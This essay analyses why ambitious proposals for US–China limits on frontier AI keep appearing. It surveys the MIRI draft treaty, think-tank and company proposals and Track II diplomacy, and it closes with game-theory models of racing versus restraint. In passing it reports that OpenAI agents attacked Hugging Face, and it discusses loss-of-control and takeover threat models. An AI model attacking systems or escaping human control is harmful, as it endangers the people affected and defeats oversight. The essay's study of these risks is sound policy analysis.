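# Why ambitious proposals for US–China cooperation on AI keep recurring

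## What the proposals are, who makes them, and the explanations for their return

Most of the companies that build frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, are American or Chinese. Since 2023 researchers, campaigners, former officials and, lately, company executives have urged the two governments to limit that work jointly. What worries them most is loss of control: developers may build systems that nobody can understand or stop, with damage that some of them think could extend to human extinction. Many have superintelligence in mind, AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all fields. (The word has become slippery. Since September 2026 "super intelligence", or SI, has also been the White House's preferred term for advanced AI in general, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported.)

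The proposals address both governments because a country that stops AI development alone expects the other to overtake it. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) guessed that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. As of early December 2026, neither government has agreed to any joint limit.

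### Ambitious proposals and modest measures

Ambitious proposals ask the US and Chinese governments to accept binding limits on frontier AI, or to place it under a shared institution or joint control. One of the most ambitious is the draft by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that campaigns against building superintelligence. The draft uses the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) needed to train a model as a rough proxy for its danger. A coalition led by the United States and China would forbid new training runs above 10^24 FLOP and would have to approve and monitor those between 10^22 and 10^24. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took roughly 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, four times the proposed limit.

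Such a count is useless if a government can train in secret. The coalition would therefore locate existing AI chips, track new ones and forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 in 2025) outside monitored facilities. It would also restrict research into better training methods, since these let developers train equally capable models with less computing power. Scher and colleagues concede that the plan gives up America's lead.

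Modest measures limit neither side's AI development. One example is the channel for reporting AI incidents that President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to set up in September 2026. Either government can use it to alert the other to a serious incident, and neither has to cancel a training run. Parallel statements are also modest measures. In late 2024, President Joe Biden and Xi both affirmed that humans should keep control of nuclear weapons. Brookings, a Washington think tank, has pointed out that the two sides negotiated only the timing and setting of that announcement. Each had its own reasons for the policy and would have kept to it anyway.

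The distinction applies to requests, and one author may make both kinds. Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) proposed an "AI red phone" and, a few lines later, a working group on "pacing the frontier", which means deliberately slowing the most advanced development. Critics also draw the distinction. R Street, a think tank that welcomes hotlines and voluntary norms but opposes enforceable limits, warns American negotiators in *AI Dialogue with China* not to let the talks drift toward such limits.

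Some requests combine binding and non-binding measures. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". According to Fortune (2026), it asked Washington to support an international effort to "develop the technical and governance tools needed" for pacing AI development. Building such tools would not bind anyone, but using them would, and the letter left open who should decide whether to use them.

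### The channels and the people

Diplomats sort talks by who takes part. *The U.S.-China AI Dialogue Would Benefit From More Stakeholders* (Xu, 2024) explains that Track I is for officials, Track 1.5 mixes officials with private experts, and Track II is for private experts alone. Information passes between the tracks by design. Organisers told the researcher for Founders Pledge's *Theories of Change for Track II Diplomacy* that both delegations expect each other to brief their governments afterwards. Yet no government has to take responsibility for what its citizens said in Track II talks. David Edelman, a former US official who takes part in the Track II dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua University in Beijing, counts that deniability as an advantage in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), because experts can try out ideas and governments can walk away from them.

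Five groups make or support the proposals. Think tanks write for officials and the press, and they disagree with one another, as the Center for American Progress and R Street do. AI safety campaigners such as MIRI tend to make the most ambitious proposals. Effective altruism is a movement that directs money and careers to where they are expected to do the most good, including reducing the risk of human extinction. Its funders seldom draft treaties, but they help pay for meetings where people discuss them. Founders Pledge, which advises donors, has supported the Brookings dialogue and others.

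Track II participants are mostly former officials and academics, and not all of them advocate binding limits. Edelman called an AI equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites, a powerful idea. But he also thought it would be hard to find any single institution that could handle the world's concerns about AI.

Surprisingly, the supporters include company leaders. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading American developers, both endorsed the July letter. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters he had discussed the need to pace AI with White House officials and his company had helped shape the letter's language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Neither company adopted a formal pause of its own.

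The groups share money and people. Helen Toner, who heads a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, used to sit on OpenAI's board. Five organisations making the same request may therefore represent fewer than five independent judgements.

### Why the return needs explaining

The governments' responses so far have been narrow. In September 2026 they announced the incident channel and a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits". Their statements, both printed in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), were almost identical, except that Washington wrote "SI" where Beijing wrote "AI". In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the two sides to compare methods for testing models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Later that month, in Shenzhen, Trump and Xi agreed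 that humans should be involved in major military decisions that use AI. None of these measures limits AI development. Bessent had said on 8 September that "We can't pause", because China would not. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

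People still make the larger request. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) was an early draft, and MIRI's followed two years later. Before the September 2026 summit, the Washington Examiner opinion piece *Tech insiders are building bunkers* urged Trump and Xi to make a strong international agreement on AI. If newcomers write each round, the repetition is little evidence of whether anyone can learn from refusal. It is better evidence when the same people or organisations ask again after being refused.

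### Explanations to test

The people who make these proposals may believe that a shared threat overrides rivalry. The Center for American Progress wrote that the two sides need not trust each other, only "comprehend the severity of the risks". Someone who thinks this way will assume that a government that refuses has not understood the risk, and will respond with more evidence of danger. The think tank, for example, proposed opening the September talks with a technical briefing on how an OpenAI model had hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. If this belief drives the proposals, they should become more common after alarming incidents even when relations are poor, the most frightened authors should ask for the most, and the proposals should say far more about the risk than about what each government would want in exchange.

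Attachment to the Cold War model is a different kind of explanation, because it concerns the form the proposals take. The 2023 draft took principles from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. In *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, Werbach (2025) reasoned from the interest Washington and Moscow shared in avoiding accidental nuclear war, though he doubted that the United States or China would give up AI uses with military value. The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP 2026) calls it a "category error" to treat AI as a class of weapons that inspectors can count and cap. It was criticising statements by the two governments, but the objection applies to many private proposals. If authors are attached to the Cold War model, we would expect them to propose caps and inspectorates even where these suit software poorly, and to mention treaties that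 worked often while leaving out those that failed. If they use the Cold War only as an illustration, we would expect them to depart from it when the technology requires. Xu found in 2024 that most participants in Track II talks on AI were foreign-policy and military professionals, which may be relevant here.

Funders could help keep these proposals going. If an agreement would avert a catastrophe, even a small chance of getting one can justify a grant, and repeated refusals barely change that calculation. Founders Pledge estimates that a session of dialogue costs $100,000 to $300,000 and considers that good value compared with ordinary policy advocacy. If funding explains the proposals and not just the meetings, grants should precede the ambitious texts, recipients should ask for more than comparable people with other backers, and requests should fade when a funder leaves. The order of events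 matters because the record would look similar if funders simply found people who already held these views.

The habits of Track II might have the same effect. The same experts meet for years and come to trust one another, and their success is easiest to measure by whether the next meeting happens. If so, familiar recommendations should reappear in successive joint statements whatever the governments did in between, and veterans should be more hopeful than newcomers. But these habits could equally make people cautious. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), a prize essay by the recent graduate Yaqi Li, counts twelve rounds of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue since 2019 and names a glossary of AI terms, a modest achievement, as the dialogue's most tangible product.

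A less flattering explanation is that proposers want publicity, and a treaty to save humanity attracts more of it than a hotline. If so, bold requests should cluster around summits, headlines should be more ambitious than the recommendations beneath them, and organisations that depend on public attention should ask for more than those that brief officials privately. There is some clustering, since the Washington Examiner piece, the Center for American Progress report and the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) all appeared in the weeks before the September summit. But sincere advisers also have most reason to speak around a summit, so timing alone cannot show that publicity is the motive. How proposers act in private would be better evidence.

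Another possible explanation is weak feedback from governments. Li describes the American researchers in Track II and the specialists who brief Congress as inhabiting "largely separate professional worlds". If this separation explains the proposals, proposers who are cut off from government should misdescribe official positions or leave them out, and those with close government contacts should ask for less. Ignorance of official positions already looks doubtful as an explanation for two of the best-documented proposals, since the Center for American Progress quoted Bessent's refusal and Scher and colleagues wrote that the political will for their agreement does not exist. Weak feedback could still explain why proposals recur, because a proposer can know that the answer is no without learning which term caused the refusal, and may lose nothing by asking again.

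All six of these explanations attribute the repetition to something about the proposers. The rival explanation is that repeating the proposals is sensible. The danger, if real, did not go away when the governments declined to act on it, and another report or meeting takes little effort. Policy windows, the short periods when events make officials willing to take up an idea prepared earlier, also open without warning. Scher and colleagues want measures ready for when leaders mobilise, and the Center for American Progress advised outsiders to keep dialogue alive until the negotiating environment improves. If proposers are reasoning this way, we should see them admit that they expect refusal for now, welcome modest measures in the meantime, and improve their drafts between rounds, above all on verification, the means by which one party checks that another is keeping an agreement. We should also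 sometimes see officials adopt an idea that was already prepared. The incident channel resembles the red phone that the Center for American Progress had requested earlier the same month, but the resemblance does not show that anyone in government borrowed the idea.

Unlike its rivals, this account has the weakness that no number of refusals can refute it, because a window could always open next year. Testing it requires examining what happened when windows did open and whether asking really had little downside. R Street's warning about drift suggests a downside, since officials who suspect that a hotline is the first step towards a cap may hesitate to agree to the hotline.

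Several of these explanations can be true at once, and different ones can apply to different people. For example, a campaigner may act out of fear while her employer times the press release to attract attention.

### Motive and merit

Whether a joint limit on AI is a good idea and would work depends on technical and political questions, such as whether 10^24 operations is a sensible threshold and whether inspectors could find hidden chips. The answers are the same whether the people proposing the limit are sincere or only want publicity or grant money. Critics have incentives too. Li notes that defence-adjacent donors and government contracts support many of the think tanks that favour competition with China, but this does not make their objections wrong.

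A proposer's incentives are a reason for caution about claims that outsiders cannot check. For example, when Track II organisers report that a private meeting changed minds in Beijing, their next grant may depend on that claim. Founders Pledge itself warns that self-promotion makes some claims of success hard to evaluate.

The incentives of the governments that would have to sign an agreement, unlike those of its proponents, bear directly on whether it would hold. NIPP argues that China is behind in several critical areas and so gains by slowing everyone else while it speeds up. If that is right, Beijing would have a reason to cheat, which is an argument against the treaty itself. If OpenAI hoped that a slowdown would preserve its lead, that would explain why Altman favours pacing but would not show whether he is right.

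## What published proposals asked for, and when they appeared, 2023–2026

One of the first requests for a shared institution came from OpenAI, which would itself have been subject to inspection. In May 2023, two months after the company released GPT-4, three of its leaders, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, published *Governance of superintelligence*. They thought the world would eventually need something like the IAEA for superintelligence, with the authority to inspect any project above a certain level of capability or computing power, require audits and restrict deployment. They also raised the idea of a yearly limit on how fast the most advanced systems could improve. Their post addressed the world in general, but Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison's essay on AI arms control, published that October, addressed Washington and Beijing directly. The draft treaty for a global compute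 cap also dates from 2023. Most of the ideas that people have since combined into ambitious proposals were in print by the end of that year.

### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute draft

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues published the full text of a proposed agreement with a commentary. They presented it as a practical version of the prohibition on superintelligence that tens of thousands of people had recently called for in a statement.

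Their argument starts from many experts' estimate that advanced AI has around a 10% chance of causing human extinction. Governments already take strict precautions against dangers hundreds of times less likely, for example in the nuclear industry. Nobody yet knows how to align a superintelligence, meaning how to make it reliably pursue the goals its developers intend. The authors conclude that the only acceptable course is to halt development until someone does, possibly for decades. Anyone who thinks alignment is nearly solved, or who puts the risk of extinction at 0.1%, has much less reason to accept the downsides of a halt.

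The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council. Other powerful states could join later, but membership would stay small so that the council could change the rules quickly. A technical body would coordinate the restrictions and the checks. If only the two countries took part, a developer elsewhere would catch up in perhaps a couple of years, so the coalition would try to recruit every other country. It would offer security and access to AI infrastructure, and threaten sanctions where those offers failed.

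Intelligence agencies and police would look for existing AI chips using supply-chain records, mandatory reports, electricity-use data, surprise inspections and whistleblower tips. New chips are easier to track because few companies can make them. Inspectors would then check, at first in person inside the monitored facilities, whether the chips were running existing models, which the agreement allows, or training new ones. Tamper-resistant devices on the chips might later do some of this checking, which would allow more kinds of use. The United States and China would each keep their own means of checking, so neither would have to rely on the council's account of the other's behaviour.

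Training methods keep improving, so a model trained at the limit of 10^24 FLOP when the agreement took effect could be much more capable than one trained at that scale in 2025. Inspectors would use interviews and whistleblowers to enforce the ban on research into better training methods and on work that undermines the checks. This looks like the weakest part of the design, because someone can think of a better algorithm without the building and power supply that thousands of chips need.

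Scher and colleagues acknowledged that under their plan the world would give up useful AI, inspections might leak secrets, and some governments might abuse their new powers. They also admitted that the political will was missing, so they offered the draft as an end goal and included a staged plan for reaching it. They thought it would work technically if governments adopted it immediately, but warned that faster progress or a wider spread of chips could make monitoring impossible. People who expect governments to refuse now, but believe that delay makes the task harder, have a reason to publish before anyone is ready to sign and to keep asking afterward.

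MIRI returned to the subject in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), which collected official Chinese statements, including the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, which the United States and China both signed, and the founding principles of China's AI safety institute. The statements show that Beijing supports international cooperation on AI risk, but they fall far short of consent to inspectors in Chinese data centres.

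### What the Center for American Progress and the companies proposed in September 2026

On 10 September 2026, two days after Bessent ruled out a pause, Adam Conner, Damian Murphy and Jonathan Fritz published the Center for American Progress report on pacing the frontier. They told readers not to expect a treaty. They wanted American officials to ask their Chinese counterparts outright whether Beijing was open to developing ways to slow AI down. Besides the red phone and the working group, they proposed three goals: an agreed definition of a "genuine security threat", a joint commitment to publish research on alignment and control, and a statement by the two presidents.

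The phrase "genuine security threat" came from a post by China Central Television, the state broadcaster, which wanted to distinguish such threats from technological competition. The broadcaster also demanded that Washington first prove its rules bind American companies. The Center for American Progress replied that this was mostly happening already, since the US government had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models for weeks. It also argued that Beijing had selfish reasons to talk, because an AI that caused nationwide chaos could threaten the Communist Party's rule, and the Party probably expects such a system to come from a hurried American company. The claim about what the Party expects is conjecture, but it shows the Center considering what Beijing wants as well as the danger.

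After the July employee letter, IFP, a Washington think tank, made a related recommendation that the two governments use their dialogue to write joint guidelines on rapid AI progress and to prepare verification methods.

Two days after the Center for American Progress report, the four biggest AI labs endorsed slower development, all within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). The labs committed to much less than that headline suggests.

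The fullest plan came from Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from the extra time. Two things had changed his mind. AI was now speeding up the development of its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He proposed three steps:

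1. Companies admit outside evaluators, with access like an employee's, to check their safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democracies agree on common safety standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress, with government help where the law requires it.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as verification allows.

Anthropic committed itself only to admitting the evaluators. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) reports that Amodei ranked possible agreements with China by difficulty. The easiest was a ban on a few plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Tests before release would be harder, a "speed limit" on self-improvement harder still, and a substantial slowdown or pause hardest of all. Altman called the evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would admit them too, but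 added that pacing did not mean stopping. Elham Tabassi of Brookings told Huamani and Chan that the companies would control the arrangement until they settled and published the details.

No number appeared until the end of November, when Amodei (2026) outlined legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would make developers wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. Anthropic would try a 14-day wait. Amodei also called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable" and wanted the US to keep its export controls while it sought coordination with China.

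Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, estimated the effect of these waits in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). A 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period of fastest progress, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and the 60-to-90-day rule would delay it by about two months. Both figures are medians from the group's own model and are very uncertain. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström was harsher. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he compared Anthropic to a driver in fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour.

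Lifland wanted the United States to pause AI research first, partly to show China that it was serious, and then to negotiate a slowdown along the lines of the MIRI draft or his own group's "Plan A". Peter Salib also wanted a deal but thought goodwill would not produce one. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) argued that China will refuse terms that keep it permanently in second place, so Washington should be ready to back its offer with a threat of "throttling". If he is right about Chinese motives, it will be hard to persuade China to coordinate while the export controls stay in place.

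### The modest proposals of 2026

Most people who wrote about the two Trump–Xi summits asked for far less. Six days before the Beijing summit in May, *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) called for talks between government technical experts that would not try to negotiate outcomes. Its immediate reason was Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model so good at finding software flaws that the company had withheld it from the public in April.

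After the presidents agreed to a dialogue, the same two authors explained for Brookings in July how to run it. They wanted specialists to compare ways of testing models and reducing risks, and each side to take precautions regardless of what the other did. They said the talks should not aim for a treaty or even shared norms. They were arguing partly against Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official who favours tight export controls. Like some safety campaigners and company leaders, McGuire wanted mutual limits, through an agreement that would place some constraints on Chinese AI and "modest constraints" on American AI.

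Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment, another Washington think tank, made similar arguments. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Singer (2026) proposed that talks start with how each side tests models for extreme risks. He rejected a grand bargain as neither realistic nor desirable, and opposed trading chips for Chinese safety promises. In July, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) argued for "AI safety in parallel", saying that each country's skill at building AI safely matters far more than agreement to do the same things. In September, Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026) wrote in *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous* that neither country was ready to slow down but that they still had plenty to discuss.

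Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, was just as cautious. In May she called a "sweeping cooperation framework" between the two countries "unrealistic", as *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026) reported. By September, in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026), she was suggesting specific measures: emergency contact points in the relevant agencies, a regular technical working group, and voluntary lists of AI-enabled cyber operations that neither side would carry out. She also wanted both governments to avoid new sanctions just before a meeting. Another Chinese scholar, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, set a condition for any American draft, which was that China would not be "folded passively" into frameworks that the United States had defined alone.

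Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat writing for the newsletter ChinaTalk before the September summit, tested some of these judgements in a small survey. He asked seven former US officials who had negotiated with China, and six people from Track II talks and AI safety, to rate twelve topics for their value and for the chance that official talks would make progress on them. Both groups thought cooperation valuable. The former officials thought progress more likely than not on only two topics, nuclear risk and using new models to repair open-source software. The other group was more hopeful about almost everything. All thirteen were Kimmel's contacts or were referred to him, and people who stay in unofficial dialogues may have been optimists from the start. Still, he concluded that talks should begin with chemical, biological and nuclear threats, and that treaties were unlikely in the near term.

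### Fifteen proposals side by side

Each proposal in the table asks something of both governments, alone or with others, and is publicly available in its author's own words. Eleven of the fifteen date from 2026, only one has a Chinese author, and none comes from 2024, although Xu and others made requests that year. Because this is a convenience sample, it cannot show whether proposals have become more frequent or what share of all proposals is ambitious. Searching for writing about summits also turns up articles published near them, so any clustering around summits probably looks stronger than it is. The one entry not yet described is *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), from Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. Among other things, it recommends a larger role for Sandia's own monitoring centre.

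| Date | Author | Request | Stated reason | Occasion | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | OpenAI | Agency modelled on the IAEA | Existential risk from superintelligence | Two months after GPT-4 | Ambitious |
| 2023 | Global compute cap treaty | Worldwide limit on training computation | Dangers of advanced AI | None clear | Ambitious |
| Apr 2025 | Sandia National Laboratories | AI at a leaders' summit; more technical experts in unofficial talks | A summit could prompt further dialogue | Trump's wish to visit China | Modest |
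| Nov 2025 | Scher and colleagues | Halt to superintelligence under a US–China-led coalition | Extinction risk | After a mass statement against superintelligence | Ambitious |
| 8 May 2026 | MacCarthy and Schonander | Dialogue between technical experts | Cyber and biological misuse | After Mythos; before the Beijing summit | Modest |
| 13 May 2026 | Singer | Talks on testing for extreme risks | Misuse that neither side can contain alone | Eve of the Beijing summit | Modest |
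| 14 July 2026 | Brookings | Regular exchange of safety methods | Shared technical risks | After the Beijing summit | Modest |
| July 2026 | Carnegie Endowment | Safety work in parallel | Each side must build AI more safely | Before the new dialogue | Modest |
| 3 Sept 2026 | Xiao | Contact points, working group | Accidents that look like attacks | Before the September summit | Modest |
| Sept 2026 | Kimmel | Working group on weapons-related risks | Interests align there | Before the September summit | Modest |
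| 10 Sept 2026 | Center for American Progress | Red phone; talks on pacing | Loss of control | After the Hugging Face attack; before the summit | Mixed |
| Sept 2026 | Amodei | Range of agreements, including a speed limit | Self-improving AI | After the Hugging Face attack; before the summit | Ambitious |
| 18 Sept 2026 | Gewirtz and Sheehan | Talks without a slowdown | A dangerous race | Before the September summit | Modest |
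| 6 Oct 2026 | Salib | Mutual pacing deal, backed by a threat | China will not accept second place | After the September summit | Ambitious |
| 1 Dec 2026 | Lifland | US pause, then a negotiated slowdown | Alignment needs many years | Day after Amodei's second essay | Ambitious |

How much authors ask for tends to depend on the danger that worries them. Those who fear superintelligence or loss of control mostly want limits, while those who worry about terrorists and hackers want exchanges of information. Two governments can help each other against a third party without restraining themselves, but if the danger comes from their own companies' most advanced models, restraint is the obvious remedy. This pattern fits the idea that proposers mean what they write.

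Some requests have hardly changed. OpenAI's 2023 proposal for a yearly limit on progress resembles Amodei's 2026 speed limit, although Amodei reached his independently enough to dismiss the 2023 calls for a pause. Thresholds of computing power appear in OpenAI's proposal, then in the compute cap treaty, and later in MIRI's proposal. Among the modest proposals, the most common request is to compare methods of testing models, and the second most common is to set up a channel for reporting incidents.

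Seven of the eleven proposals from 2026 appeared in the month before a Trump–Xi meeting, but five of those seven were modest, and Amodei's was the only fully ambitious one. The ambitious authors seem to respond more to events in AI, such as a new model, a public statement or another author's essay. New capabilities also influenced the modest authors. Brookings, for example, called the Mythos announcement the turning point for reviving official talks. If summit publicity were the main motive for ambitious proposals, more of them should have appeared before a summit.

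Authors who made two proposals usually changed what they asked for. MacCarthy and Schonander first asked for a dialogue, then proposed a design for it once the governments had agreed to hold one. Xiao's second proposal was more specific than the first. Amodei's second essay turned towards domestic law, and Lifland complained that it said little about international coordination. These changes are some evidence that authors adjusted their requests, but the repeat proposals span less than seven months, which is a short time for judging whether they learned from experience.

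The more modest proposals discuss earlier failures the most. Singer and Brookings both cover the official AI talks in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans sent technical experts, while the Chinese sent diplomats who wanted to talk about export controls and other political disputes. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* says instead that the channel ended because generalists ran it for institutions that lacked technical capacity and authority over frontier models. Kimmel recalls that the Chinese military did not take the US defence secretary's call during the 2023 spy balloon crisis, although a hotline existed. The Center for American Progress, which wanted a new hotline, mentioned the "mixed history" of such lines in only one clause.

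The table has eight modest proposals, six ambitious ones and one mixed. But MacCarthy and Schonander wrote two of the modest ones, and Carnegie researchers wrote or co-wrote three. Five groups of authors therefore made modest proposals and six made ambitious ones, so the table doesn't show which kind is more common. Other evidence suggests that modest proposals are. In May, MacCarthy and Schonander listed five other recent calls for US–China cooperation on AI, and described none of them as a request for binding limits. Ambitious proposals may simply be better known, since the Associated Press and Axios both covered the company leaders' proposed slowdown, while most of the modest proposals appeared on think tanks' websites or in specialist outlets.

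All these counts leave out people who want no cooperation. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2025) judged cooperation with China on AI unlikely and urged the United States to extend its lead as far as possible.

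## Whether a shared threat makes rivals cooperate: models, experiments, climate and the pandemic

People who ask for joint limits on AI usually answer the charge of naivety by arguing that a government needn't like its rival, or care about humanity at large, to give up a race that could kill its own citizens. Two law professors, Craig Martin and Michael Kelly, made this case with game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on what others choose. Their *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (2026) called mutual restraint on frontier AI "the rational choice for each state". *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, published the next day, added that governments can constrain frontier development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit.

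### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

Critics see the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does. In October 2025, the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, made this objection to the call for a ban on superintelligence. It noted that the chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba had announced a roadmap to superintelligence in September, with more than $53 billion of investment. The institute concluded that an American pause would give China an enormous advantage.

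Optimists reply that the race is a stag hunt, an argument Boris Babic and Brian Wong made in Fortune (2026). Hunters who work together catch a stag, while a hunter working alone can catch only a rabbit. The game has two stable outcomes, in which everyone hunts the stag or everyone hunts rabbits, because each hunter will go after the stag only if he expects the others to do the same. Babic and Wong count preventing dangerous misunderstandings between the two governments as part of the "stag", so their version of the argument supports better communication more directly than it supports a cap on training.

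In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argued for much more cooperation, starting from their opponents' assumptions. People who want the United States to race assume that the first state with superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this, act rationally and put their own survival first. They argued that, if so, a nuclear power that expected a rival to neutralise its deterrent would have a reason for sabotage or even war. The advantage would be decisive only if capabilities jumped very quickly, which is also when developers are most likely to lose control. Anyone who kept control would have as much power over their own citizens as over foreign armies. A state that understood these dangers would race only if it expected the other to race.

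This argument depends heavily on its assumptions. It does not apply to governments that expect AI to bring broad, gradual gains, and Katzke and Futerman themselves thought the main American aim in 2024 was a general technological lead. They were also confident about verification because they expected a superintelligence project to look very different from civilian AI. That is harder to believe now that the companies closest to superintelligence sell their most advanced models to the public.

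### A worked example

Suppose two states each choose whether to race or hold back. Leaving catastrophe aside, each state values racing alone at 4, mutual restraint at 3, a race by both at 2 and holding back alone at 1. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each state does better by racing whatever its rival does, getting 4 instead of 3 if the rival holds back and 2 instead of 1 if the rival races.

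Now suppose a catastrophe is also possible, and each state would lose 10 from it, whoever caused it. Its probability is 0.25 if both race, 0.20 if only one does and zero if neither does. The expected loss (size times probability) is therefore 2.5 when both race and 2 when only one does. The last column of the table is for a sceptical state that believes the probabilities are only a quarter as large.

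| What happens | Ignoring catastrophe | Worried state | Sceptical state |
|---|---|---|---|
| It races alone | 4 | 4 − 2 = 2 | 4 − 0.5 = 3.5 |
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 − 2.5 = −0.5 | 2 − 0.625 = 1.375 |
| It holds back alone | 1 | 1 − 2 = −1 | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 |

Two worried states are in a stag hunt, in which each does better by matching the other's choice. Holding back yields 3 rather than 2 if the other holds back, and racing yields −0.5 rather than −1 if the other races. Mutual restraint and a mutual race are therefore both stable once the states reach them.

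If one state is sceptical, cooperation collapses. Racing is again that state's best choice whatever its rival does, since it gets 3.5 rather than 3 if the rival holds back and 1.375 rather than 0.5 if the rival races. The worried state can work this out, so it races too, because it then gets −0.5 rather than −1. It rates this outcome lower than the sceptic rates any outcome.

Both states must believe in the threat, and each must also be confident enough that the other does. A worried state should hold back only if it puts the chance that the other will do the same above one in three. If two worried states each believe there is a 70% chance that the other is a sceptic, both will race, although both would have held back had they known that the other was worried.

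This gives proposers a reason to keep supplying evidence of danger. The sceptical state need not become as worried as its rival, because once its probability estimates exceed half the worried state's, it too prefers restraint if the other holds back. But at 60% of the worried state's estimates, it would need to be about 78% sure that the other would hold back, while the worried state needs to be only 33% sure. Mildly worried governments therefore need much better verification than frightened ones.

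Agreement is possible without changing anyone's mind, because even the sceptic prefers mutual restraint (3) to a mutual race (1.375). But the sceptic gains 0.5 by cheating, so an agreement would need inspectors likely to catch cheating and a penalty large enough to outweigh the gain. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argued for such a pact, with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes in place of trust. In her view, restraint is rational only when each side is confident that the other is also constrained.

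The numbers are invented, and the value of 3 that both states place on mutual restraint is especially doubtful, because a pause that kept China in second place might be worth less to Beijing than to Washington. If China valued mutual restraint at less than 2, it would race even if it shared every American fear. Salib had this kind of refusal in mind when he proposed backing an offer with threats. In the example, the danger also disappears when both states hold back, but in practice it would remain if a developer in a third country carried on.

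### Whose fear counts

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) develops a more general model. Two of its seven authors work with the Future of Life Institute, the campaign group behind the October 2025 call for a ban, so this is partly an advocates' model, though its assumptions are explicit. The model assumes that a state that pauses adds no risk, while a state that races accepts a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. The paper then varies how far one state leads, how much the winner gains, how bad a loss of control would be, and how sure everyone is that superintelligence can be built.

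In the model, if losing control of AI looks terrible enough, both states pause whatever the other does. If it looks tolerable, both race, especially when they are nearly level. Between those extremes are a stag hunt and a fourth situation, called Subversion, in which the leader is frightened enough to pause but the laggard races on to overtake it. American officials fear something close to this would happen if the United States stopped first.

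They also found that states are more likely to race when they are sure superintelligence is possible, because they see a prize within reach. An alarming new model could therefore push governments toward cooperation as well as racing, since it makes the danger easier to believe in and the prize look closer.

Roussel and colleagues concede that the room for a moratorium currently looks limited, though they think it is growing because people increasingly perceive the risk. Their evidence includes more than 30,000 signatures on a 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause, and polling in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. But only governments' perceptions matter in their model, so a poll of Americans is indirect evidence about the White House's perceptions and no evidence about Beijing's.

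Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, also wanted cooperation, but they expected policymakers who have no experience of superintelligence to dismiss it as science fiction. They saw one benefit in this complacency, because a government that doesn't believe in superintelligence is less likely to start a war to prevent it. They also thought that China did not yet seem set on racing to superintelligence, so an American sprint to get there first might start a race. Official views are hard to read from outside, but ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) reported that each government saw the other as the problem. That fear is different from the one that produces a stag hunt.

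### Experiments on common enemies and shared goals

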